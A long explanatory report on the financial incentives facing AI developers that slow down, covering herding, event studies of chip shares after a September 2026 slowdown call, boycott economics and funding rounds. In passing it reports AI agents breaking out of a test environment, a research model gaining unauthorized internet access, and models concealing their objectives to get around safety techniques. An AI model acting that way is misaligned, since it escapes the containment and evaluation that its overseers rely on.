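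Fund managers who stayed out of technology shares risked losing their jobs. Technology shares made up 17% of the market at the end of September 1999 and nearly doubled in value over the next five months. If all other shares had stayed flat, a fund with no technology would have trailed the market by about 17 percentage points. Chevalier and Ellison estimated that trailing by ten points in a year nearly doubled the chance that a mutual fund manager in their mid-thirties would lose their job.

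Julian Robertson, who ran Tiger Management, one of the largest hedge fund firms, was well known for buying shares that looked cheap. The firm held few technology shares, and in 1999 he sold almost all of them. His clients began to leave. In October Tiger made them wait six months instead of three to withdraw their money, but its Jaguar Fund still lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of the year. Robertson announced in March 2000 that he was closing the fund, just as technology shares started to fall.

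Soros Fund Management held about as little technology stock as Tiger at the end of 1998. Its chief investment officer, Stanley Druckenmiller, later said that the firm had bet on a crash too early. In the third quarter of 1999, the firm raised technology from less than 20% of its share portfolio to about 60%. Its Quantum Fund gained from the last months of the boom and attracted new money. Investors withdrew money when the shares fell, but the firm survived.

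Soros adapted by giving up its caution, and it kept its clients. Tiger stayed cautious and closed, which is an example of selection among funders rather than adaptation. Robertson's experience also suggests that a long record gives limited protection. It can make an employer more patient, but Tiger's clients could still leave despite his past results.

Tiger's closure is weak evidence that caution alone ruins a fund. A fund that avoids rising shares earns less than its rivals but need not lose money, so Tiger's losses must have come from its other investments or from bets against technology. Brunnermeier and Nagel estimate from the returns of Tiger's Jaguar Fund that it was betting against technology shares between January 1999 and March 2000. They report no similar collapse at Omega Advisors, another of the five largest managers, which also held relatively little technology stock. But they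 had complete data on withdrawals only for the Soros and Tiger funds, and their agreements with data suppliers barred them from publishing individual funds' returns.

Popular investments often disappoint later even without a bubble. *The Price Impact of Institutional Herding* (Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo, 2010) cites several studies in which shares that many professional investors bought together rose at first but did poorly over longer periods. A manager who refuses to follow may therefore lose clients before being proved right, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model. In a 2001 speech, Jean-Claude Trichet, then head of France's central bank, said that some investors had decided it was "better to be wrong along with everybody else".

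### Doubts about price and doubts about safety

Robertson thought technology shares were overpriced, not that the companies' products were dangerous. An investor who thinks shares are overpriced expects to profit, or at least avoid a loss, when other investors come to agree. But someone who refuses to fund an AI developer on safety grounds may think its shares are a bargain. Even if the developer later causes serious harm, its early investors may already have sold at a profit, so objectors could be right about the danger and never recover the returns they gave up.

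Clients might accept this cost if they knew about it from the start. Many of Tiger's clients presumably wanted high returns and left when Robertson failed to deliver them. A fund that promised to avoid certain developers could attract people who shared its concerns and would tolerate several poor years, though it might attract less money overall. Funders who worry about safety can also invest in a developer that holds back. They would then share in the industry's growth and lose out mainly if that developer fell behind its rivals, so Tiger's experience is less relevant to them than to a fund that avoids AI altogether.

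### How venture funds differ

Hedge funds mostly trade shares that already exist, so Tiger's refusal to buy took no money directly from technology companies. A venture fund that declines a funding round withholds new capital from the developer. A venture fund can also survive an unpopular decision for longer, because its clients' money is locked in. If Tiger had been able to keep its clients' money for even two more years, it would have outlasted the boom.

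For a venture firm, the danger comes when it raises its next fund. It will have sold few of its stakes by then, so clients must judge it largely on paper valuations. A fund that backed a fast developer may report a large gain before it receives any cash. If a careful developer delays a model and postpones its next funding round, its backers have no new price to report, even if the delay has made the company more valuable.

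New firms probably feel this pressure most. *Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options* presents a model in which new managers prefer short-term investments because these reveal their skill sooner, while a few experienced managers pursue profitable long-term ones. Data on US mutual funds support the model's predictions. A new venture firm has a similar reason to want its investments to rise quickly in value on paper, whereas an established firm can more easily wait for a cautious developer to prove its worth.

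Venture returns also make it costly to miss a single success. Suppose a fund invests $10 million in each of ten companies. Six fail, three return the original money, and one returns twenty times the investment, so the fund turns $100 million into $230 million. If it had backed a seventh failure instead of the big winner, it would have $30 million. If it had backed the winner but the three companies that broke even had failed, it would still have $200 million. A partner who expects returns like these has good reason to fear missing the next leading AI developer more than backing several bad ones, even without any wish to follow the crowd.

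This argument is weaker for developers that are already very large. An investor who bought into Anthropic at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion would make twenty times their money only if the company's value passed $19 trillion. Fear of missing a huge winner should therefore influence early investors in new developers more than investors who join the largest funding rounds. Late investors may still worry about being the only fund in their peer group without a stake.

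Venture investment tends to come in waves, as Hirshleifer and Teoh note, though some of this may only look like herding. It would be hard to repeat Chevalier and Ellison's study for venture capital to find out whether partners who resist a wave damage their careers. Researchers would need to know which deals each partner had turned down, and venture firms rarely publish that.

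## Share-price reactions to news of AI slowdowns and delays

Share prices are public, so shareholders' reactions are easier to study than venture investors' decisions. When a listed company delays a model or its chief executive calls for caution, economists can measure the reaction with an event study, which compares the share's return after the news with the return it would probably have had without it.

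### How an event study works

Researchers first use several months of earlier data to estimate how closely a share follows the market. Its beta is the percentage it typically moves when the market moves by 1%, and its alpha is its average return on days when the market doesn't move. The part of a day's return that these numbers don't explain is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

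On September 14, 2026, for example, the chip designer Nvidia fell 3.4% while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 0.48%. If we assume that Nvidia's alpha is 0.1% and its beta is 1.8, its expected return was 0.1 + 1.8 × (−0.48), or about −0.8%, and its abnormal return was −2.6%. The formula slightly understates the effect of the news because Nvidia is a large part of the S&P 500, so its own fall lowers the market return.

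The significance of a 2.6% fall depends on how much the share price usually moves. If Nvidia's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, a fall at least this large happens on about one ordinary day in ten.

Adding companies helps less than it seems to when they all react on the same date. Suppose a researcher averages the abnormal returns of 20 chip companies, each with a standard deviation of 2%. If the companies move independently, the average has a standard deviation of 0.45%, and a fall of 2.6% would be extraordinary. But chip shares tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two is 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is 1.45%, and the 20 companies provide about as much information as two independent ones. Anything else that affected chip shares that day would also affect all 20. A study of 20 announcements on 20 different days would be much stronger,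 but nothing like that exists for calls to slow AI development.

### The first trading day after the slowdown call

Dario Amodei published his call for slower capability growth on a Saturday, so investors couldn't trade on it, or on his rivals' support for it, until Monday, September 14. In Asia, where markets opened first, SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, closed down 10.7% and South Korea's main index lost 3.3%, according to Choe's (2026) closing report for the Associated Press, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. Among memory-chip makers, SK Hynix closed down more than 6% and Samsung Electronics more than 4%. In early European trading, the chip-equipment maker ASML lost more than 5% and the chipmaker Infineon more than 7%, as Sunil (2026) reports in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*. Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric, which sell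 electrical equipment, also fell.

In New York, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a common measure of chip shares, was down almost 6% during the morning, while some of the biggest buyers of chips rose. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%. Amazon fell 1.6%.

The S&P 500 closed down just 0.5%, and more of its members rose than fell. The chip suppliers Arm, Marvell and Applied Materials lost between 7.1% and 9.7%, according to *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) from APA, Austria's national news agency. Technology shares as a group fell 1.67%, but communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Those two companies therefore probably kept their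 morning gains.

Other news that day could also have moved prices. Oil rose to nearly $110 a barrel in the morning after an attack on a Saudi pipeline, then fell back to $105.68. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5% for the first time in almost three years, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate that Wednesday. Higher rates make data centers more expensive to finance. A month later, investors' worries about rates hurt shares in chip companies and data-center operators, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026).

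These pressures probably explain only a small part of the gap between chipmakers and other companies. The ten-year rate ended the day just 0.02 percentage points above Friday's level, and expensive oil hurts many industries besides chips. SoftBank's fall is harder to interpret because OpenAI had also postponed its listing that weekend, delaying a large payday for SoftBank and other early investors.

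The fall in chip shares was also unexceptional for 2026. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) ranks a 7.88% drop on November 24 as the index's fourth-worst day of the year, and September 14 is not among the three worse days. The index fell another 6.4% on December 4 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). The day before the November drop, it had risen 14.03% because Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. News about who would run one company thus moved chip shares more than a call from the leaders of four frontier developers to slow the technology down.

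### What investors may have believed

Luria, the equity analyst, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell AI infrastructure far more than those that buy it. If AI stops improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google can stop building data centers and collect the income from those they already have. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which greatly increased its cash flow.

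The sums involved make this plausible. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $720 billion in 2026, mostly on AI data centers, according to *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (Veiga, 2026). Cutting that by a tenth would save them up to $72 billion a year. Amazon and Alphabet had already each fallen about 5% on a single day in June as investors questioned whether the spending would pay off. Amazon's fall on September 14 fits this explanation less well. Amazon buys as many chips as the others, but it also rents computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI and owns stakes in both, so it may have more to lose if they slow down.

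Dan Ives, another technology analyst, thought slower progress at OpenAI and Anthropic would give Meta, software companies and other model developers time to catch up. He added that Chinese developers were not slowing down, and one of them, Z.AI, had raised $5 billion that weekend. If investors expected Meta to catch up, its shares should have gained more than those of Alphabet, whose models were already among the best. Alphabet gained about half a percentage point more than Meta that morning, which fits Luria's explanation better, but the difference is too small to show which explanation is right.

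Investors may also have shared Luria's doubt that the developers would slow down. Timothy Arcuri of UBS called the debate a significant new risk for chip companies but didn't expect a massive slowdown, because the leading developers had recently committed to large new infrastructure projects. He thought chip shares were vulnerable because investors were already counting on a very favorable build-out.

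A modest fall in share price could reflect either a small risk of a severe slowdown or a large risk of a mild one, because nobody can observe the probability and the severity separately. For example, if a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 40%, an abnormal return of −2.6% implies that investors raised its probability by 6.5 percentage points.

Chip shares regained part of their losses on Tuesday, according to International Business Times' *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover* (2026). The rebound could mean that investors had overreacted, but on Monday President Trump had also dismissed the need for new controls on AI, which made a government-backed slowdown less likely.

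Gains in other industries suggest that some investors did take the warnings seriously. Shares in the software companies Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe, which had fallen earlier because investors feared competition from AI, rose 5% to 8% on September 14. The cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta gained 12% to 14%. A slowdown doesn't obviously help companies that sell protection against AI attacks, but Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. Investors were therefore reacting to at least two messages, that AI was more dangerous than they had thought and that its leading developers wanted to slow down.

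Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against mortgages before the 2008 crisis, suggested that the calls for a slowdown might be a cover for growth that was already weakening. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) summarizes his objections, including his claim that warnings of danger work as advertising before a share offering. Other investors who suspected weak demand would have sold chip shares for reasons unrelated to safety. Weak demand would explain the rise in software shares only if investors also concluded that AI products were selling badly.

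### Suppliers and developers

Chip suppliers have different interests from developers. Nvidia loses very little when one developer holds back alone, because that developer's rivals can buy the chips it no longer needs. If all developers hold back together, each can save money on computing without losing customers to a rival, but Nvidia and other suppliers have no faster-moving developer to sell to instead.

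Nvidia would profit from Huang's public position, though he may sincerely believe it. On September 15 he argued against slowing AI development and said that companies should wait to release products until they know the products are safe, instead of asking the government to step in. He thus accepted that a company might hold back alone but opposed collective restraint. The same conflict of interest could affect Nvidia as a funder, because Randall reports that in September it was discussing investing up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

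The evidence that investors expected developers to escape harm is weaker than the evidence about suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares on September 14. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their share prices are a poor measure of the value of their AI models. Shares in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, fell 2% after Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but SpaceX also has a large rocket and satellite business, and a one-day fall of that size could easily be chance.

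SoftBank's shares fell as much as 13% during the day, but the company secured an $11.87 billion loan to finance its investment in OpenAI, exceeding its $10 billion target (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*). The loan is weak evidence that lenders were less worried about the slowdown than shareholders, because they had probably agreed on much of it before the weekend.

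Share prices fell further when investors feared restrictions imposed from outside. On November 5, after Democratic victories in the US midterm elections, chip shares fell 12.25%, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) attributes the losses to worries that the new Congress would restrict data-center construction. The larger fall in suppliers' shares makes sense, because a legal limit would bind every developer, whereas developers can abandon a voluntary slowdown.

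But all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell on November 5, including the one that contains Alphabet and Meta. If investors had simply expected big chip buyers to save money, shares in that sector should have held up. Investors may have worried that the buyers would lack the capacity to serve their customers, or they may have been selling everything in a panic. Ehsan (2026) noted in *Tech Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020* that nobody had announced any bad news that day, so even the political explanation is uncertain.

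### News about single companies

Alphabet had the best-known share-price fall after an AI announcement. On February 6, 2023, Google presented Bard, its rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Two days later, Reuters reported that an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion, while the S&P 500 fell 1.1%. Assuming a beta of 1.1 and no alpha, the abnormal return was about −6.5%, far too large to dismiss as ordinary variation.

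People have drawn opposite lessons from this episode. Google had rushed to respond to ChatGPT and embarrassed itself, so the fall in its share price may show that investors punish carelessness. But Google had also kept a similar chatbot, LaMDA, away from the public, partly because it worried about false or harmful answers. Investors may have cared little about the telescope error and decided that Google had fallen behind Microsoft, which had presented its own AI search engine on February 7. In that case, part of the $100 billion loss was a delayed penalty for caution. The share price alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The loss was temporary. By mid-May, after Google had shown a series of new AI products, its shares were worth more than before the error.

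In a more recent case, The Wall Street Journal reported on May 15, 2025, that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 series, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta's shares fell about 2.4% on a day when the S&P 500 rose 0.4%, so the abnormal return was close to −3%. The reason for the delay was the model's quality, not its safety. Investors see a delay of that kind as a sign that a company's technology is weak, but a company that delays a model because it is dangerous may convince them that its technology is strong. The shares of a developer that held back for safety could therefore fall less, or even rise.

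Academic event studies have examined other kinds of AI news. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), by Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, estimated how much of each US company's work generative AI could do. After the release of ChatGPT, the shares of the companies most exposed to generative AI by this measure returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than those of the least exposed. Investors therefore expected many users of AI to benefit from it, though this study also relies on a single event that affected all the companies at once.

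Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided that weakness in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by studying several major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Interest rates on long-term US bonds typically fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. In the economic model they used, such a fall means investors expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity, were less likely. That is surprising if investors saw each new AI model as a step toward either extreme.

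Another group of economists, led by Jeremy Bertomeu, studied Italy in April 2023, when a privacy order made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. Italian companies more exposed to the technology had returns about 9% lower than less exposed ones. Restricting a model can evidently be expensive for the businesses that use it. The study doesn't show what the restriction cost OpenAI, which had no listed shares and did not choose the restriction.

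### Whether investors can make caution cheaper

Investors who care about safety might try to change these incentives by refusing to own shares in incautious developers or by buying more shares in cautious ones. If enough investors shun a company, its share price falls and its cost of capital (the return investors require for financing it) rises.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), calculated how large this effect is likely to be. When some investors sell, others must hold the shares instead. The new holders then have more money in those companies than they would otherwise choose, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. The effect depends on three things: the fraction of all investment money that shuns the companies (s), the companies' fraction of the stock market (d), and the correlation between their returns and those of other shares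 (ρ). AI shares are unusually volatile, so the version below also includes v, the variance of the shunned shares divided by that of the market:

increase in cost of capital = market risk premium × s/(1 − s) × d × (1 − ρ²) × v

The market risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares compared with safe assets. If 10% of investors sell, s/(1 − s) is 0.11, so the remaining 90% must each hold 11% more of the shunned shares. A small d means these shares are a small part of anyone's portfolio, so holding more of them adds little risk. A high ρ means investors can offset most of the extra risk by owning less of something similar.

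Suppose incautious developers make up 2% of the stock market, the risk premium is 5%, the correlation is 0.7, and the developers' shares are three times as volatile as the market, so v is 9. The last column assumes that investors' required return starts 4 percentage points above the growth rate of the companies' profits.

| Share of investors who refuse to hold the companies | Increase in cost of capital (percentage points) | Fall in share price |
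|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| 25% | 0.15 | 3.7% |
| 50% | 0.46 | 10% |
| 80% | 1.84 | 31% |

A boycott by a tenth of all investors would hardly matter to a developer. If Anthropic's share price had been 1.3% lower in its $65 billion round of May 2026, it would have sold a 6.8% stake instead of 6.7%. Buying extra shares in a cautious developer has a similarly small effect, because other investors will sell once the price rises a little. Berk and van Binsbergen also found no detectable effect when companies joined or left a well-known index of socially responsible US shares. They concluded that investors who want to change a company should buy its shares and use their votes. That advice is hard to follow at Anthropic, where the founders' company and the trust hold most of the power.

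Critics reply that real investors are much less willing to buy what others sell than the model assumes. Many funds track an index or follow fixed rules about their holdings, so they don't buy more when a share becomes slightly cheaper. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, 2021) estimated that each dollar investors move into the stock market as a whole raises its value by about five dollars, whereas standard models imply almost no effect. For individual shares, a common estimate is that buying or selling 1% of a company moves its price by roughly 1%. If so, a boycott by a tenth of investors would lower the price by about 10% instead of 1.3%, and Anthropic would have had to sell 7.4% of itself to raise its $65 billion.

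Tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies provide some evidence for a larger effect. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found that many pension funds and universities avoided these companies, and that their shares returned more than those of comparable companies. The boycott could explain the higher returns if it lowered share prices, but so could the companies' greater risk of lawsuits, for which investors would want compensation. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi later argued that the companies' high profits and low investment could explain the returns without any boycott.

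Even an effective boycott could backfire. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2022), Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that heavily polluting companies polluted more when capital became more expensive, while cheaper capital made little difference to companies that were already clean. A developer short of money might similarly cut its safety tests before anything that brings in revenue.

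Both sides of this debate assume large stock markets, where thousands of investors can replace one another. A private funding round has far fewer investors. If Amazon had withheld its $50 billion from OpenAI's $122 billion round on safety grounds, the other investors would have had to contribute 69% more to replace it. A few large funders can therefore affect a private developer's cost of capital far more than many more small shareholders can affect a listed developer's.

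## Funding histories of AI developers that held back

Most frontier developers were private companies when they held back, so their funding rounds are the best record of how investors responded. The record is hard to interpret because rounds come months apart and a developer's sales can double in between. A large round after a delay may mean that investors approved of the delay, or only that they liked the company enough to accept it.

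### Anthropic and the Department of War

In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. About two weeks later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its Claude models because the company would not let the Department of War use them for every lawful purpose. Anthropic's contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, or 1.4% of the company's annualized revenue of $14 billion. The government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was more dangerous because it could drive away customers that sell to the military. Anthropic's finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, though Anthropic was suing and had a reason to give a high estimate.

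Some investors were alarmed, and Reuters reported in early March that several were trying to calm the dispute. Microsoft, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, filed a court brief supporting the company. In May, with the dispute unresolved, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

Sales growth can account for the whole increase in valuation. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, had reached $47 billion by then, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Revenue had grown 3.4-fold since February, while the valuation had grown 2.5-fold. Investors paid 27 times annualized revenue in February and 20.5 times in May, the latter according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. This ratio usually falls as a company grows, because less of its growth lies ahead. These figures therefore don't show that investors either penalized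 or rewarded the refusal.

Anthropic was growing so fast that a moderate penalty could easily go undetected in these numbers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission. It also suggested that the dispute had drawn attention to this status. If investors had discounted the shares by a tenth, Anthropic would have been worth about $1.07 trillion in May without the discount, and nobody could have detected the difference.

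The refusal pleased some consumers, and Claude's phone app rose to the top of Apple's US download chart within days. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so new app users can account for only a little of its growth that spring.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War within hours of Trump's order, and about a month later it completed its $122 billion round. Investors thus gave very large sums both to the developer that refused the department's terms and to the one that made a deal. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, so the two developers differed less than it might appear.

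The dispute could still become expensive for Anthropic. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and has told them that customers may demand extra protections in their contracts.

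### The limited release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, while it was fighting the government in court, Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos to the public. It gave access to around 50 organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. The next month it closed its $65 billion funding round.

Holding back Mythos probably helped Anthropic raise money, because describing a model as too good at hacking for general release also advertises it as very capable. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the first organizations with access, so several of Anthropic's largest funders could test the model themselves.

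The limited release also cost Anthropic fewer sales than it would have if the company had had spare computing power. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a company scrambling for capacity because it had not expected so much demand for its coding and office products. When most chips are already serving paying customers, a large new model has to take capacity from products that are selling well. Limiting the release may therefore have cost Anthropic little revenue at first, and the shortage gave it a commercial reason to do so in addition to the safety one.

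The State of AI, a commentary site, similarly argues that Anthropic gave up unusually little by publicly warning of existential risk for five years, because the warnings set it apart from its rivals while it continued to build. Withholding Mythos was a more substantial step than a warning, but it had some of the same benefits for the brand.

### Anthropic's share offering

Companies are legally liable for what they say about risk in a prospectus, so those statements are a better test of what investors will accept than an executive's speeches. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in the filing that Anthropic made public on October 26 describe risks. According to Nolan, these include the possibility that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their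 objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure whether they are safe.

In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that safety could reduce its sales, because its assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. As he reads the filing, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its AI research. Investors who read it the same way had little reason to expect a costly delay.

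Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong. On November 10, the company planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later, it priced 980 million shares at $83, selling 19% more shares at a price 6% above the top of the range (Anthropic, 2026). AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts the company's valuation at that price at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81.3 billion, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

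Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that they closed their first day just above $97, a gain of 17%, although US share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows. A gain of that size is normal. By finance professor Jay Ritter's count, US offerings since 1980 have risen by a little under a fifth on their first day on average, because companies and their banks tend to set the price low.

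Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the valuation discussed for Anthropic fell from about $2 trillion to about $1 trillion before the company settled on a range of $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Amodei called for a slower pace during this period, but Anthropic also had a weak third quarter and AI shares fell sharply. The offering shows that enough investors were willing to buy despite the warnings, but not whether they would have paid more for a company that gave none.

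### OpenAI's pauses and postponed listing

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. On August 18, after its agents had broken out of a test environment, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

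The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and both followed security failures. Any company whose software had broken into other companies' systems would have had legal and commercial reasons to stop and repair its defenses. The pauses count as holding back, but they are weak evidence of how funders would treat a developer that stopped before anything had gone wrong.

OpenAI's funders did not visibly abandon it. SoftBank was still borrowing more money for its OpenAI investment in mid-September, after the first pause. By November, OpenAI had lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, which was still 47% above its valuation in the spring. Expectations for Anthropic, which had not paused, also fell that autumn.

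Between the two pauses, Altman ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026. He called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given concerns about safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also said he was happy to do the necessary safety work as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

OpenAI had other reasons to delay its IPO. Ma notes that The New York Times had reported in June, eleven weeks earlier, that the company was leaning toward a delay. A leading consideration was SpaceX's offering, after which its shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. The war with Iran had also unsettled markets. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, considers the safety fears valid but wonders whether executives find it easier to discuss future catastrophes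 than present problems. She adds that investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and now have to wait longer to sell.

Postponing a stock market listing could make it easier for an AI developer to hold back later, though it doesn't count as holding back because it doesn't delay any model. A private company doesn't have to explain a bad quarter to public shareholders. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI needs to be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

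### Developers with no product or a weak safety record

Safe Superintelligence has given up more revenue than either Anthropic or OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with two colleagues in June 2024. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe AI more capable than people, so that commercial pressure would not rush them. Although the company had no revenue, investors provided $1 billion that September at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion.

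These investors were willing to wait, but they may have been paying for Sutskever's scientific reputation. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, also before it had a product and without any promise to stay out of the market. Safe Superintelligence had also said that it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so its backers could expect speed as well as care. The $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised by late 2025 is also small for frontier AI, at less than a twentieth of Anthropic's round in May 2026.

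Investors have been at least as generous to xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, despite its poor safety record. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Around the end of that year, people used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children, and regulators in several countries opened inquiries. On January 6, 2026, during that scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, above its $15 billion target. The investors had probably agreed to most of this before the scandal broke, and many were betting on Musk. SpaceX bought xAI a month later, so SpaceX's record offering in June also funded xAI, though buyers were paying for rockets and satellites too.

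Z.AI, a Chinese developer, raised $5 billion on the September weekend when the heads of four rivals called for a slower pace. The call can't have prompted the deal, since one of this size takes weeks to arrange, but the timing suggests that funders were happy to back a company outside that group.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, asks a panel of outside experts to grade developers on safety. The table compares the panel's December 2025 grades with the next valuation investors gave each company.

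| Developer | Safety grade | Next valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | $380 billion (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | C+ | $852 billion (spring 2026) |
| xAI | D | about $230 billion (January 2026) |
| Z.AI | D | about $7 billion (January 2026) |

The companies with better grades were worth more, but four companies are far too few to establish a pattern. If grades had nothing to do with valuations, the two companies with a C+ would still take the top two places one time in six. Money may also improve grades, because a rich company can pay for the safety staff, tests and published reports that impress the experts. Google DeepMind, which got a C, and Meta's AI business, which got a D, have no valuations of their own because they belong to larger companies. The highest grade the panel awarded was only a C+.

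### What a 90-day delay would cost

We can't tell from these cases what a long delay would cost a developer with large computing bills. Sharma suggests that directors ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, including which bills would continue. Anthropic's published figures are enough to build a rough version of this model.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $16.4 billion per 90 days. Its purchase and lease obligations for the following twelve months come to $70.7 billion, according to EconoTimes. The calculation rests on three assumptions:

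- With a new model, revenue grows by another 45%, as it did in the third quarter. Without the model, it stays flat.
- The company keeps selling its existing models, and no customers leave.
- The obligations fall due evenly over the year. In practice they probably start lower and rise.

| Over 90 days | Launch on time | Launch delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $23.8 billion | $16.4 billion |
| Obligations due, mostly computing | $17.4 billion | $17.4 billion |
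| Left for wages and everything else | $6.4 billion | −$1.0 billion |

The delay costs $7.4 billion in lost sales. If the new model would have produced only half the growth, the cost is $3.7 billion. If the developer also lost a tenth of its existing revenue because customers left, the cost is $9 billion.

Fixed commitments to pay for computing roughly double the cost of the delay. If each dollar of sales requires 50 cents of computing, a company that paid only for the computing it used would save $3.7 billion on the lost sales, so the delay would cost it a net $3.7 billion. The 50-cent figure is also an assumption, but it is close to the overall ratio in the second quarter, when Forlini reports $5.6 billion of computing costs and $11.6 billion of revenue.

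Anthropic would save much less. In September, it expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, and it must pay about 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which carries a Reuters report. If its spending with Google or Amazon falls short of the agreed amount, it has to pay the difference. It can cancel most of the capacity it rents from xAI, but only with 90 days' notice, so even if it gave notice on the first day of the delay, it would keep paying for that capacity until the last day.

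Anthropic signed most of these contracts in the eleven months through August 2026. Its managers had customers to serve and presumably weren't thinking about pauses, but the contracts have made every later pause more expensive. Anthropic could reduce the waste during a delay by using spare capacity to run more safety tests or serve customers who had been waiting for computing power.

The company could afford a delay costing $7.4 billion, which would use up 3% of its funds. It already had $131 billion, and the offering and a private sale of shares to chip-industry companies brought in almost $118 billion more before fees, counting the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.

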